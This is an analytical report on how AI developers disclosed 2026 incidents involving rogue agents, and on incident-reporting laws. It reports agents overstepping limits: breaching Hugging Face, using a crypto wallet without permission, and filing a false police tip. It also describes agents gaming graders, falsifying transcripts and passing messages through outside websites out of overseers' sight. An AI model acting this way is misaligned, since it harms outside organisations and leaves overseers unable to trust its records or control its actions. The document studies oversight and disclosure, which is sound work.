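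Companies might respond to the rule by publishing papers on their own websites instead of submitting them, though Vishwarupe and colleagues think the prestige of peer review would keep them interested. That may be true of research papers, but companies justify most releases in system cards, which never go through a conference, so the rule would not apply to them unless regulators or customers adopted it too. The proposed trial of the panel would also handle at most five papers a year. Its members would come from a small pool of specialists, many of whom have worked with the companies. The proposal excludes anyone who has collaborated with the developer in the previous five years, which makes the panel more independent but harder to fill.

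Repeating a test does not guarantee that it measures the right thing. Some models can now detect tests and behave differently during them, so two teams could get the same reassuring result and both be wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require authors to state which version of the model they tested, in what setting, and how far the result might differ in real use, which would disclose the uncertainty without reducing it.

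### What the documents leave out

Document audits are good at showing whether a company published something, when, and in how much detail. They can reveal a missing safety framework, a model card published late, a weakened pledge, or a figure that was reported last year but not this year. Each of these is itself a failure of disclosure, and a company cannot easily deny it because the evidence is public.

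These audits cannot establish whether a company left anything out. Suppose two developers each publish a card with 20 test results, but the first ran only those 20 tests while the second ran 26 and omitted the six most alarming results. Their cards have the same format and level of detail, so they get the same score under any rubric based only on documents. The second developer may even look safer, since its published results are better.

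To tell the two apart, an auditor needs a list of tests from a source other than the finished card. Developers could register their tests in advance, as drug sponsors do. Alternatively, an employee could report the six dropped tests, or the company could open its internal records to an outsider.

Some companies have begun to allow that kind of access. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that by December 2026 OpenAI had announced it would let in at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. How much these outsiders can find will depend on whether they may search the test records themselves, because an auditor who sees only the 20 results the company selected can learn no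 more than someone reading the card.

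## The incidents of 2026: who disclosed what, and when

Some AI incidents leave traces outside the company responsible, such as an entry in a victim's logs or a false tip in a police inbox. Outsiders can check these incidents more easily than the tests behind a system card. Between July and November 2026, enough such incidents became public to compare when each one happened, when the developer noticed it and when everyone else found out. A dash in the table marks a point that remains unclear.

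| Incident | Event | Developer learned | Told those affected or government | Public learned | Who detected it | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Breach 16 July, OpenAI's role 21 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | The victim's announcement |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure |
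| Meta: outside systems | — | — | — | 5 August | — | Followed two rivals' disclosures |
| OpenAI: German website | May | Weeks before the press report | — | 4 September | — | Reuters |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | — | Early September | Anthropic | Preparing records for an outside review |
| Google | May | — | — | September | — | Press reports |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | — | 10 September | — | — | — |
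| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Late September | Early October | 9 October | Anthropic | No outside prompt known |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | 25 September | — | Mid-October | OpenAI | Its new disclosure framework |
| OpenAI: email scripts | Weeks before disclosure | — | Nobody affected | 18 November | — | No outside prompt known |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, and other accounts differ slightly. By OpenAI's dates, it warned Hugging Face nine days after the breach began, while Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the gap at ten. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates the first contact between the companies to 16 July, and OpenAI dates it to 17 July. OpenAI made that first contact as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data,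 and did not yet know that its agents were the attackers.

### Most of the delay came before discovery

The next table separates the delay between an event and its discovery by the developer from the delay between discovery and disclosure. It gives ranges where only the month of an event is public.

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to public | Event to public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
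| Anthropic: earliest of the three breaches | 85–114 days | 6 days | 91–120 days |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | 6–8 months | Under 6 weeks | 7–8 months |
| Anthropic: false police tip | About 2 months | About 2 weeks | 70–100 days |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 91 days | About 3 weeks | About 110 days |
| OpenAI: German website | — | At least some weeks | 96–126 days |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company notified the three affected organisations three days after identifying the breaches, although it had reached only two of them when it published. But the earliest breach had gone unnoticed for at least 85 days. A rule requiring publication within a day of discovery would have cut the time from that breach to publication from at least 91 days to at least 86. Finding the breach within a week, and still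 taking six days to publish, would have cut it to at most 13.

Evidence of the incidents had been in Anthropic's records since April. The company started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500.

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts, and that the agent overlooked a set of runs with internet access. Staff found these runs, which included the January incident, in August while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

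OpenAI was also slow to notice what its agents had done. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October the company added four events from June to its disclosure page, three of which it had not known about until August or September. In one, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had no permission to use. *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ*, from the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, dates the discovery to 25 September, when OpenAI was extending its monitoring to older records. The wallet held test tokens with no real value, so the event matters mainly as a warning.

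OpenAI says it now monitors all its evaluations and all its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. By 16 October it had disclosed a 6 October incident in which a model that grades other models tried to upload fraudulent reports. One quick disclosure is weak evidence that the monitoring works, but better monitoring addresses the longest part of the delay.

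### What OpenAI knew before the breach

The nine days in the Hugging Face case run from the breach, but OpenAI had seen its agents misbehave in similar ways well before that. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking evaluation in which agents were again communicating, and the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software, and they shut it down. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the breach of Hugging Face began on 11 July.

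OpenAI says the people in charge of incident response did not understand at the time what the messages between agents meant. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. One team in a large company can therefore know something for weeks before anyone with the authority to disclose it hears about it. A reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an event would have to specify whose knowledge counts.

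In its first statement on the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and did not mention the earlier warnings. News outlets led with those warnings when the technical report came out 36 days later, for example in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

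An early warning from OpenAI might have helped other developers. Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's public statement, which suggests that no earlier message through the Frontier Model Forum had prompted a review. Anthropic could have found its April breach about eight weeks sooner if OpenAI had told the Forum's members about its runaway agents in late May and Anthropic had searched as quickly as it did in July. An earlier search might also have prevented a later breach, since the breaches took place between April and July, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary.

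### Security incident or research finding

In May, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board. OpenAI knew about this before the public did, and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. Reuters made it public in early September.

SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, explains that OpenAI handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident and announced it the day after making the connection. OpenAI regarded the wiki episode as *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that its developers did not intend, and of a kind it had already described in its research and safety notes. The distinction may be useful to engineers, but the wiki's owner had to deal with the agents' edits either way. It also gives developers a reason to classify an awkward event as misalignment, which has no disclosure deadline.

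OpenAI accepted part of the criticism. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. Reuters then found, using evidence from six independent investigators, that OpenAI's agents had left messages on ten more websites, including a chemistry teacher's site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers. The messages resembled spam, and the agents had not hacked the sites. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing more serious events first, which is reasonable but left outsiders to discover the minor ones.

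On 16 September, twelve days after the first Reuters report, OpenAI published six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the company's page listed 19 incidents. OpenAI created the page voluntarily, but the timing suggests that press coverage was a major reason.

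### Who started each disclosure

The press forced the disclosures about the German website and Google's May event, as it had forced Meta's in March. Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta* describes how The Information and The Verge revealed that an internal AI agent had given an employee bad advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorised engineers for almost two hours. Meta had given the event its second-highest severity rating.

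Hugging Face partly forced OpenAI's disclosure in July. Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then came forward promptly, but Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence and might well have identified the company without its help.

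Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July is better evidence of willingness to speak, because the two victims it reached had not noticed anything and might never have found out otherwise. Its decision was easier than OpenAI's, though, because OpenAI had already disclosed a worse incident. Anthropic's post listed several ways in which its own case compared favourably, including that it had found the breaches itself and that its models had used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's had broken out.

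Meta followed on 5 August, becoming the third competitor in 15 days to disclose break-ins by its agents. The timing suggests that companies are less afraid to disclose once a rival has done so. But the summer's disclosures are a poor guide to periods with less press attention, because journalists were asking every developer whether it had had any incidents, and a company that denied it risked an embarrassing correction.

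The later cases are more encouraging. *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026) reports that on 9 October Anthropic disclosed the false murder tip sent to Philadelphia police, the government form and a third event, in which an agent took data from a state website without paying for it. *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times) reports that on 18 November OpenAI disclosed a near miss, in which one of its agents wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI disclosed this event even though no outsider could have noticed it, but the White House was by then pressing developers to report.

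Disclosures that developers started were not always faster. Anthropic's April breach became public after 91 to 120 days, and the German website incident after 96 to 126. However, Anthropic was unaware of the breach for almost all of that time, while OpenAI had known about the website for weeks.

### Why the table gives no disclosure rate

It would be useful to know what share of the incidents they discover developers disclose. If *D* is the number disclosed and *C* the number that companies know about and conceal, the rate is

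*D* / (*D* + *C*).

Manifold Security, a company that sells protection for AI agents, keeps a public ledger of harmful agent actions that the agents' operators did not intend. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the ledger contained 59 incidents on 30 October. It can't be used to calculate the disclosure rate, because it doesn't include incidents that companies concealed. If companies disclosed all 59, the rate would be 100% if they concealed no others, 50% if they concealed another 59, and 10% if they concealed another 531. Some of the 59 became public without the company's consent, so the number that companies disclosed is also uncertain.

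The public record also omits incidents that nobody has discovered, and outsiders cannot distinguish these from concealed ones. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not mean they had had none. Meta disclosed one about two weeks later. Google's May event happened before the article appeared.

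Other counts use different definitions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both overstepped limits and used deception. California's attorney general has counted 80 incidents at OpenAI, while the company's page listed 19 in mid-October. Incidents added later or a broader definition may explain part of the gap, so the difference does not prove that OpenAI hid the rest.

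Manifold also calculated a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and the company's disclosure. This probably understates the true delay, because incidents with long delays may not be in the ledger yet. Suppose ten incidents happen on 1 June, and companies disclose five after 30 days and five after 150. A ledger compiled on 1 September would include only the first five, with a median delay of 30 days. By December it would include all ten, and the median would be 90 days.

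Two independent searches of the same records could be used to estimate how many incidents are missing. If a developer finds 20 incidents in its logs, an auditor finds 20, and 10 are on both lists, each search has found about half and the true total is probably near 40. Public ledgers can't serve as the two lists, because they depend on the same disclosures. The estimate would also leave out incidents that both searches tend to miss, such as those in which an agent has falsified its own log.

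A simple count also gives a one-line notice the same weight as a full report. Manifold judged that companies had fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of the incidents, and the exact model and version in only 12%. Manifold has a commercial interest in showing that disclosures are inadequate, but others can easily check whether a disclosure names the model.

### The terms of the outside investigation

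OpenAI's early statements about the breach left many questions open. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure from within the industry and said that OpenAI's president had avoided journalists' questions the day before. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed report with OpenAI's contribution of seven bullet points. On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

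*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. These are 18 of the 74 days from an agent's first attempt to get out on 8 May to OpenAI's discovery on 20 July. Nearly all the data came from the last seven days, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the investigators' window as 7 to 13 July.

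The investigators were to answer seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI requested the question about whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour. The investigators agreed not to examine how well the safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI had investigated and fixed it properly. Their remit also excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

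OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether it had removed anything important that the text did not mention. They wrote that it had not. One redaction they mentioned concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. This arrangement is useful for confidential evidence because readers learn whether something important is missing, even if they cannot learn what it is.

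Within these limits, OpenAI cooperated well. It had planned to host the investigators on its premises for two days but invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. The investigators took no payment, but they analysed the data with an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using free access worth an estimated $400,000. This was a weakness because the model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

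OpenAI revealed on 5 August that its agents had used a secret message board, but it did not disclose the scale. Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had first said the models were searching for the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automated marking worked so that they could fool it, which would have let them cheat on every task.

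They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, mostly in small trials, so that the record showed an action the agent had not taken. Developers depend on such records to discover incidents. A company could search them honestly and tell the public it had found nothing, because an agent had altered the evidence.

The excluded questions matter most for judging OpenAI's openness. Outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own report to learn what the company knew in May and why it let the evaluations continue. The investigators did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by the San Francisco news site Mission Local, praised the investigators' work but said it hardly addressed OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

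A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. Failing that, the reader suggested legally requiring companies to submit to investigation after sufficiently serious incidents. METR similarly wants independent researchers to lead or review such investigations, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

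In November, OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, "deep access" to its systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this can include unreleased models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. The evaluators will study how models behave and how well OpenAI monitors them. None of the assignments described covers how managers respond to a warning, which was the main gap in the August investigation.

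### What followed for the developers

OpenAI has faced official scrutiny since July. California's attorney general announced an investigation, although state officials had decided that the Hugging Face breach fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Members of Congress demanded records, with little success, according to Mission Local. In November, California sued the company. The attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

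Other developers' lawyers will probably read the case as a warning against disclosing long lists of incidents, whatever evidence the state relies on. But the suit cannot show how much disclosure alone harmed OpenAI, because the company also had the most serious known incident, and Hugging Face had reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI said anything. If OpenAI had concealed its role and investigators had later traced the agents, it would have faced a further accusation.

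The incidents themselves also disrupted the companies' work. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and Anthropic stopped its hacking evaluations on the day its review found signs of trouble. A responsible company would have taken these steps even if it had never told the public, though disclosure may have made them harder to avoid or reverse.

Commercial results are no better as a measure, because new models also affect sales. By October, OpenAI had replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with a new flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Suppose a new model would have raised a developer's sales by 10%, but news of an incident reduced the increase to 7%. An observer might see the growth and conclude that disclosure had not hurt sales. There are far too few frontier developers to separate the two effects statistically, as was attempted in the share-price study of cyber-attacks.

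### Warnings that also advertise

Developers also voluntarily disclose alarming capabilities in their models. In April 2026, a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. KQED reports that the model did so and also found a way to reach the wider internet. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

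Both announcements gave governments and security teams information they needed. Customers also learned from them that the company had built an exceptionally capable model, so the announcements are weak evidence that the company would be as ready to publish a failure of its safeguards.

A company can admit a failure and advertise its models in the same statement. In its first account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI admitted a serious failure of containment. It also described the incident as involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities", included a chart of recent models' hacking performance, and encouraged security teams to apply for access to its models. Anthropic's account of its own three breaches was less flattering to its models, since the company stressed that they had used only basic techniques.

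In July, OpenAI published a candid report about a misaligned internal model that it had taken offline, but did not share the report on its official account. According to Zvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the company worried that people would see the report as self-promotion. Suspicion of hype can therefore mean that fewer people see a useful warning.

A warning is more credible when the developer gives something up by issuing it. OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, which probably cost it some sales, although restricted access can also make a product seem more desirable. Test results from a government institute are harder to dismiss as marketing, as are details that reflect badly on the developer, such as how long a failure went unnoticed.

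## Disclosure laws in operation

For less than 15 months, the US government required companies to disclose what the most powerful AI models could do. President Biden imposed this duty by executive order on 30 October 2023, relying on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to tell the government about the training, who held the model's weights, how they protected the training and the weights from theft, and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

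The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department was using these powers. The government kept the reports confidential, so outsiders could not tell whether any company had found something alarming. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

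The order required companies to report test results even if nothing had gone wrong. If it had remained in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report on the unreleased model that later helped break into Hugging Face. The state laws passed since then mostly require reports only after someone has been hurt.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the same thresholds as New York's law. A frontier developer is one that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and a *large* frontier developer also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company is covered as soon as it starts training such a model, and later fine-tuning counts towards the operations total.

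Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new model by its release date. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk with each release. Developers can include the information required at release in a system card. Publishing the card three weeks late, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, could now break the law if the model is above the threshold. A developer may still weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

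The incident report can be very short. It must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to send the report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, which may be the police.

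Large developers must also send the office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, points out that Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. If a developer is equally likely to start using a model at any point in a 13-week quarter, the chance that a deadline falls within the first six weeks of use is 6/13, or 46%, so the model would more often than not be announced before the summary was due. The paper proposes that developers write a report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would close this gap.

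The public cannot obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through public-records requests. The office may pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce an annual report with anonymised totals.

National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, failing to publish a required document or making false statements about its compliance. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the fines do not apply to them.

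The legislature weakened the bill before passing it. According to a September 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's proposed power to adjust parts of the law by regulation.

### The Hugging Face breach, clause by clause

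SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of the definitions use the term *catastrophic risk*, which has a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | What happened in July 2026 | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and a person dies or suffers injury | No known theft of OpenAI's weights, and no injury | No |
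| A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm | An autonomous cyberattack, but with limited damage | No |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or suffers injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury | No |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | A secret message board and some falsified records, during a hacking test | Disputed |

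The breach closely matched part of the second clause. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, and the only requirement they didn't meet was the amount of damage.

An incident must satisfy all three parts of the deception clause. When Arnold and Llerena went through them in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The secret message board, and the falsified transcripts that outside investigators found in August, make deception easier to argue but do not prove it. The agents were mainly trying to fool the program that marked their answers, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that cheating on a test is different from subverting the company's monitoring. The counterargument is that staff use the same transcripts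 to monitor what agents have done.

KQED reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them. The exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

The part about increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena consider an incident with little financial damage and no injuries too remote from a disaster on the scale the law describes. That reading is reasonable, but the clause concerns the risk an incident reveals, so an incident that did little damage could still qualify. An agent that breaks into one company's live systems without being told to might do the same to a hospital. The AI company has to judge this before it files a report, and it has an interest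 in concluding that the risk has not increased. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often need a report to find out whether an incident shows deception or greater risk.

Officials decided that the breach did not qualify. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He did not go through the clauses, and the investigators' findings about falsified records came 16 days later. In September, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

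Legislators at the hearing had little reason to ask about deception, because their briefing paper omitted the only clause that might have applied. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, also made the law sound narrower than it is. She said that a loss of control would have to threaten 50 people or $1 billion in damage, but the statute covers a loss of control that injures one person.

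Anthropic's three breaches were further from the threshold. Its representative, Kyla Guru, told the hearing that the models believed they were still inside an exercise, which makes it hard to say they were deceiving the company. She also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving non-frontier models but does not require it.

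A mandatory report on the Hugging Face breach would have added almost nothing to what the public knew. OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers on 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August. On 21 July, it had already published a longer account than the law requires.

### Doubts about compliance

Bauer-Kahan told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, and that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. By January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI counted two companies that publicly appeared to be covered. Outsiders cannot easily check such a count, because developers have no general duty to publish how much computing power they used.

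She then asked Snow whether the state's reporting portal had received anything. He replied that his office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but gave no number. He acknowledged that everything the state knew about the summer's breaches had come from voluntary disclosure. Afterwards, the office briefed developers on their duties under SB 53 and began writing procedures for handling extreme cases.

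An empty portal could mean that companies are complying fully, since few events meet the definition, or that they are ignoring the law. The exemption from public-records requests makes it hard for anyone outside the state government to tell which. The first annual report will not settle the question if it contains no incidents.

The internal-use summaries would be a better test of compliance, because a large developer that assesses these risks has to submit them even if nothing goes wrong. Snow said his office could receive them but did not say whether it had. Without revealing anything sensitive, the state could publish how many large developers have filed a summary.

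State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. That bill would also have required annual outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after OpenAI's leaders and eight members of Congress opposed it. Wiener was defending his own work while running for Congress, so his claim deserves some caution. But even OpenAI, which SB 53 regulates, has since called for the law to be strengthened.

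### The attorney general's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was able to investigate the Hugging Face breach without SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation and a subpoena served at the end of September, about ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The subpoena also covers other cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI. Bonta said that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks, including during testing.

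OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). California sued the company in November.

Other authorities have opened inquiries. Singh, in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, reports an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission and a request for information from attorneys general in 15 states, led by Iowa's.

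A subpoena can obtain details that SB 53's short report would leave out, such as what managers knew in May. But an investigator has to know about an incident before asking about it. In this case, Hugging Face had detected the attack and announced it publicly. No attorney general would have known to ask about an incident that left no trace outside the company.

### Other laws and pending bills

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law. Arnold and Llerena say that all three define a critical safety incident identically, so the breach would have raised the same doubts in each state. New York's law differs mainly in how quickly developers must report. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they will have 72 hours to disclose an incident, and that a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules. Those rules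 could clarify what counts as deception without new legislation.

The EU's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses *systemic risk*. Developers of such models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act does not set a minimum of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage.

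Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice. Its deadlines for a first report are two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but the Act still applies to the company.

In Congress, Representative Nathaniel Moran has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act. According to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*, developers would notify the Commerce Department of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. The department would alert Congress to the most serious cases within 48 hours. CNA describes another bill that would require reports of dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Either bill could cover events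 that have not yet caused harm.

A dash in the table marks a term omitted from the comparison.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if urgent | Anonymised annual totals | $1 million per violation | In force |
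| New York's RAISE Act | Same definition | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Annual reports from the new office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Same definition | — | State agency | — | — | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Confidential | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
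| Moran's bill | Dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | 7 days | Commerce Department, then Congress for the most serious cases | — | None specified | Not passed |

The EU could fine a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* calls the American penalties small and notes that enforcement is untested. It adds that state legislatures have to pass a new law to change their computing thresholds, while the EU's rules are more flexible.

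The deadlines would have made no difference in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI went public before all of them. Counting from 20 July, it would have had until 23 July under New York's rule, 25 July under the EU code's rule for cybersecurity breaches and 27 July under Moran's bill. Deadlines matter more when only the company knows about an incident. OpenAI knew for weeks that its agents had used a German website, and the public found out only when Reuters reported it. However, OpenAI would probably not have had to report that incident under the definition that the three states share.

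CBS News reports that President Trump signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. California's law already lets developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's reporting rules, if the Office of Emergency Services has designated it as having equivalent or stricter standards. A developer that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal standard violates California law. Voluntary federal guidance, if designated, could therefore become binding on the developers that choose it.

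### OpenAI's notice to the EU

GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's home state did not require such a notice. The notification is the clearest sign so far that the broader EU rules lead to more reporting.

This is only one case, and OpenAI might have sent the notice without a legal duty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by METR, leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That could exclude the unreleased model, but probably not GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The Commission also could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, so the threat of an immediate fine does not explain the July notice.

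GovAI adds that the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Anthropic looked for and found its own breaches because OpenAI made a public statement, and a confidential notice to the European Commission would not have prompted that search. Arnold and Llerena write that the Commission can share information from these notices with other governments that sign confidentiality agreements. They would like the United States to use this route, since a notice about an American company may be most useful to American agencies.

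They also criticise state laws that restrict what officials may do with internal-use assessments, because the assessments are much less useful if they stay "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

### The White House accord

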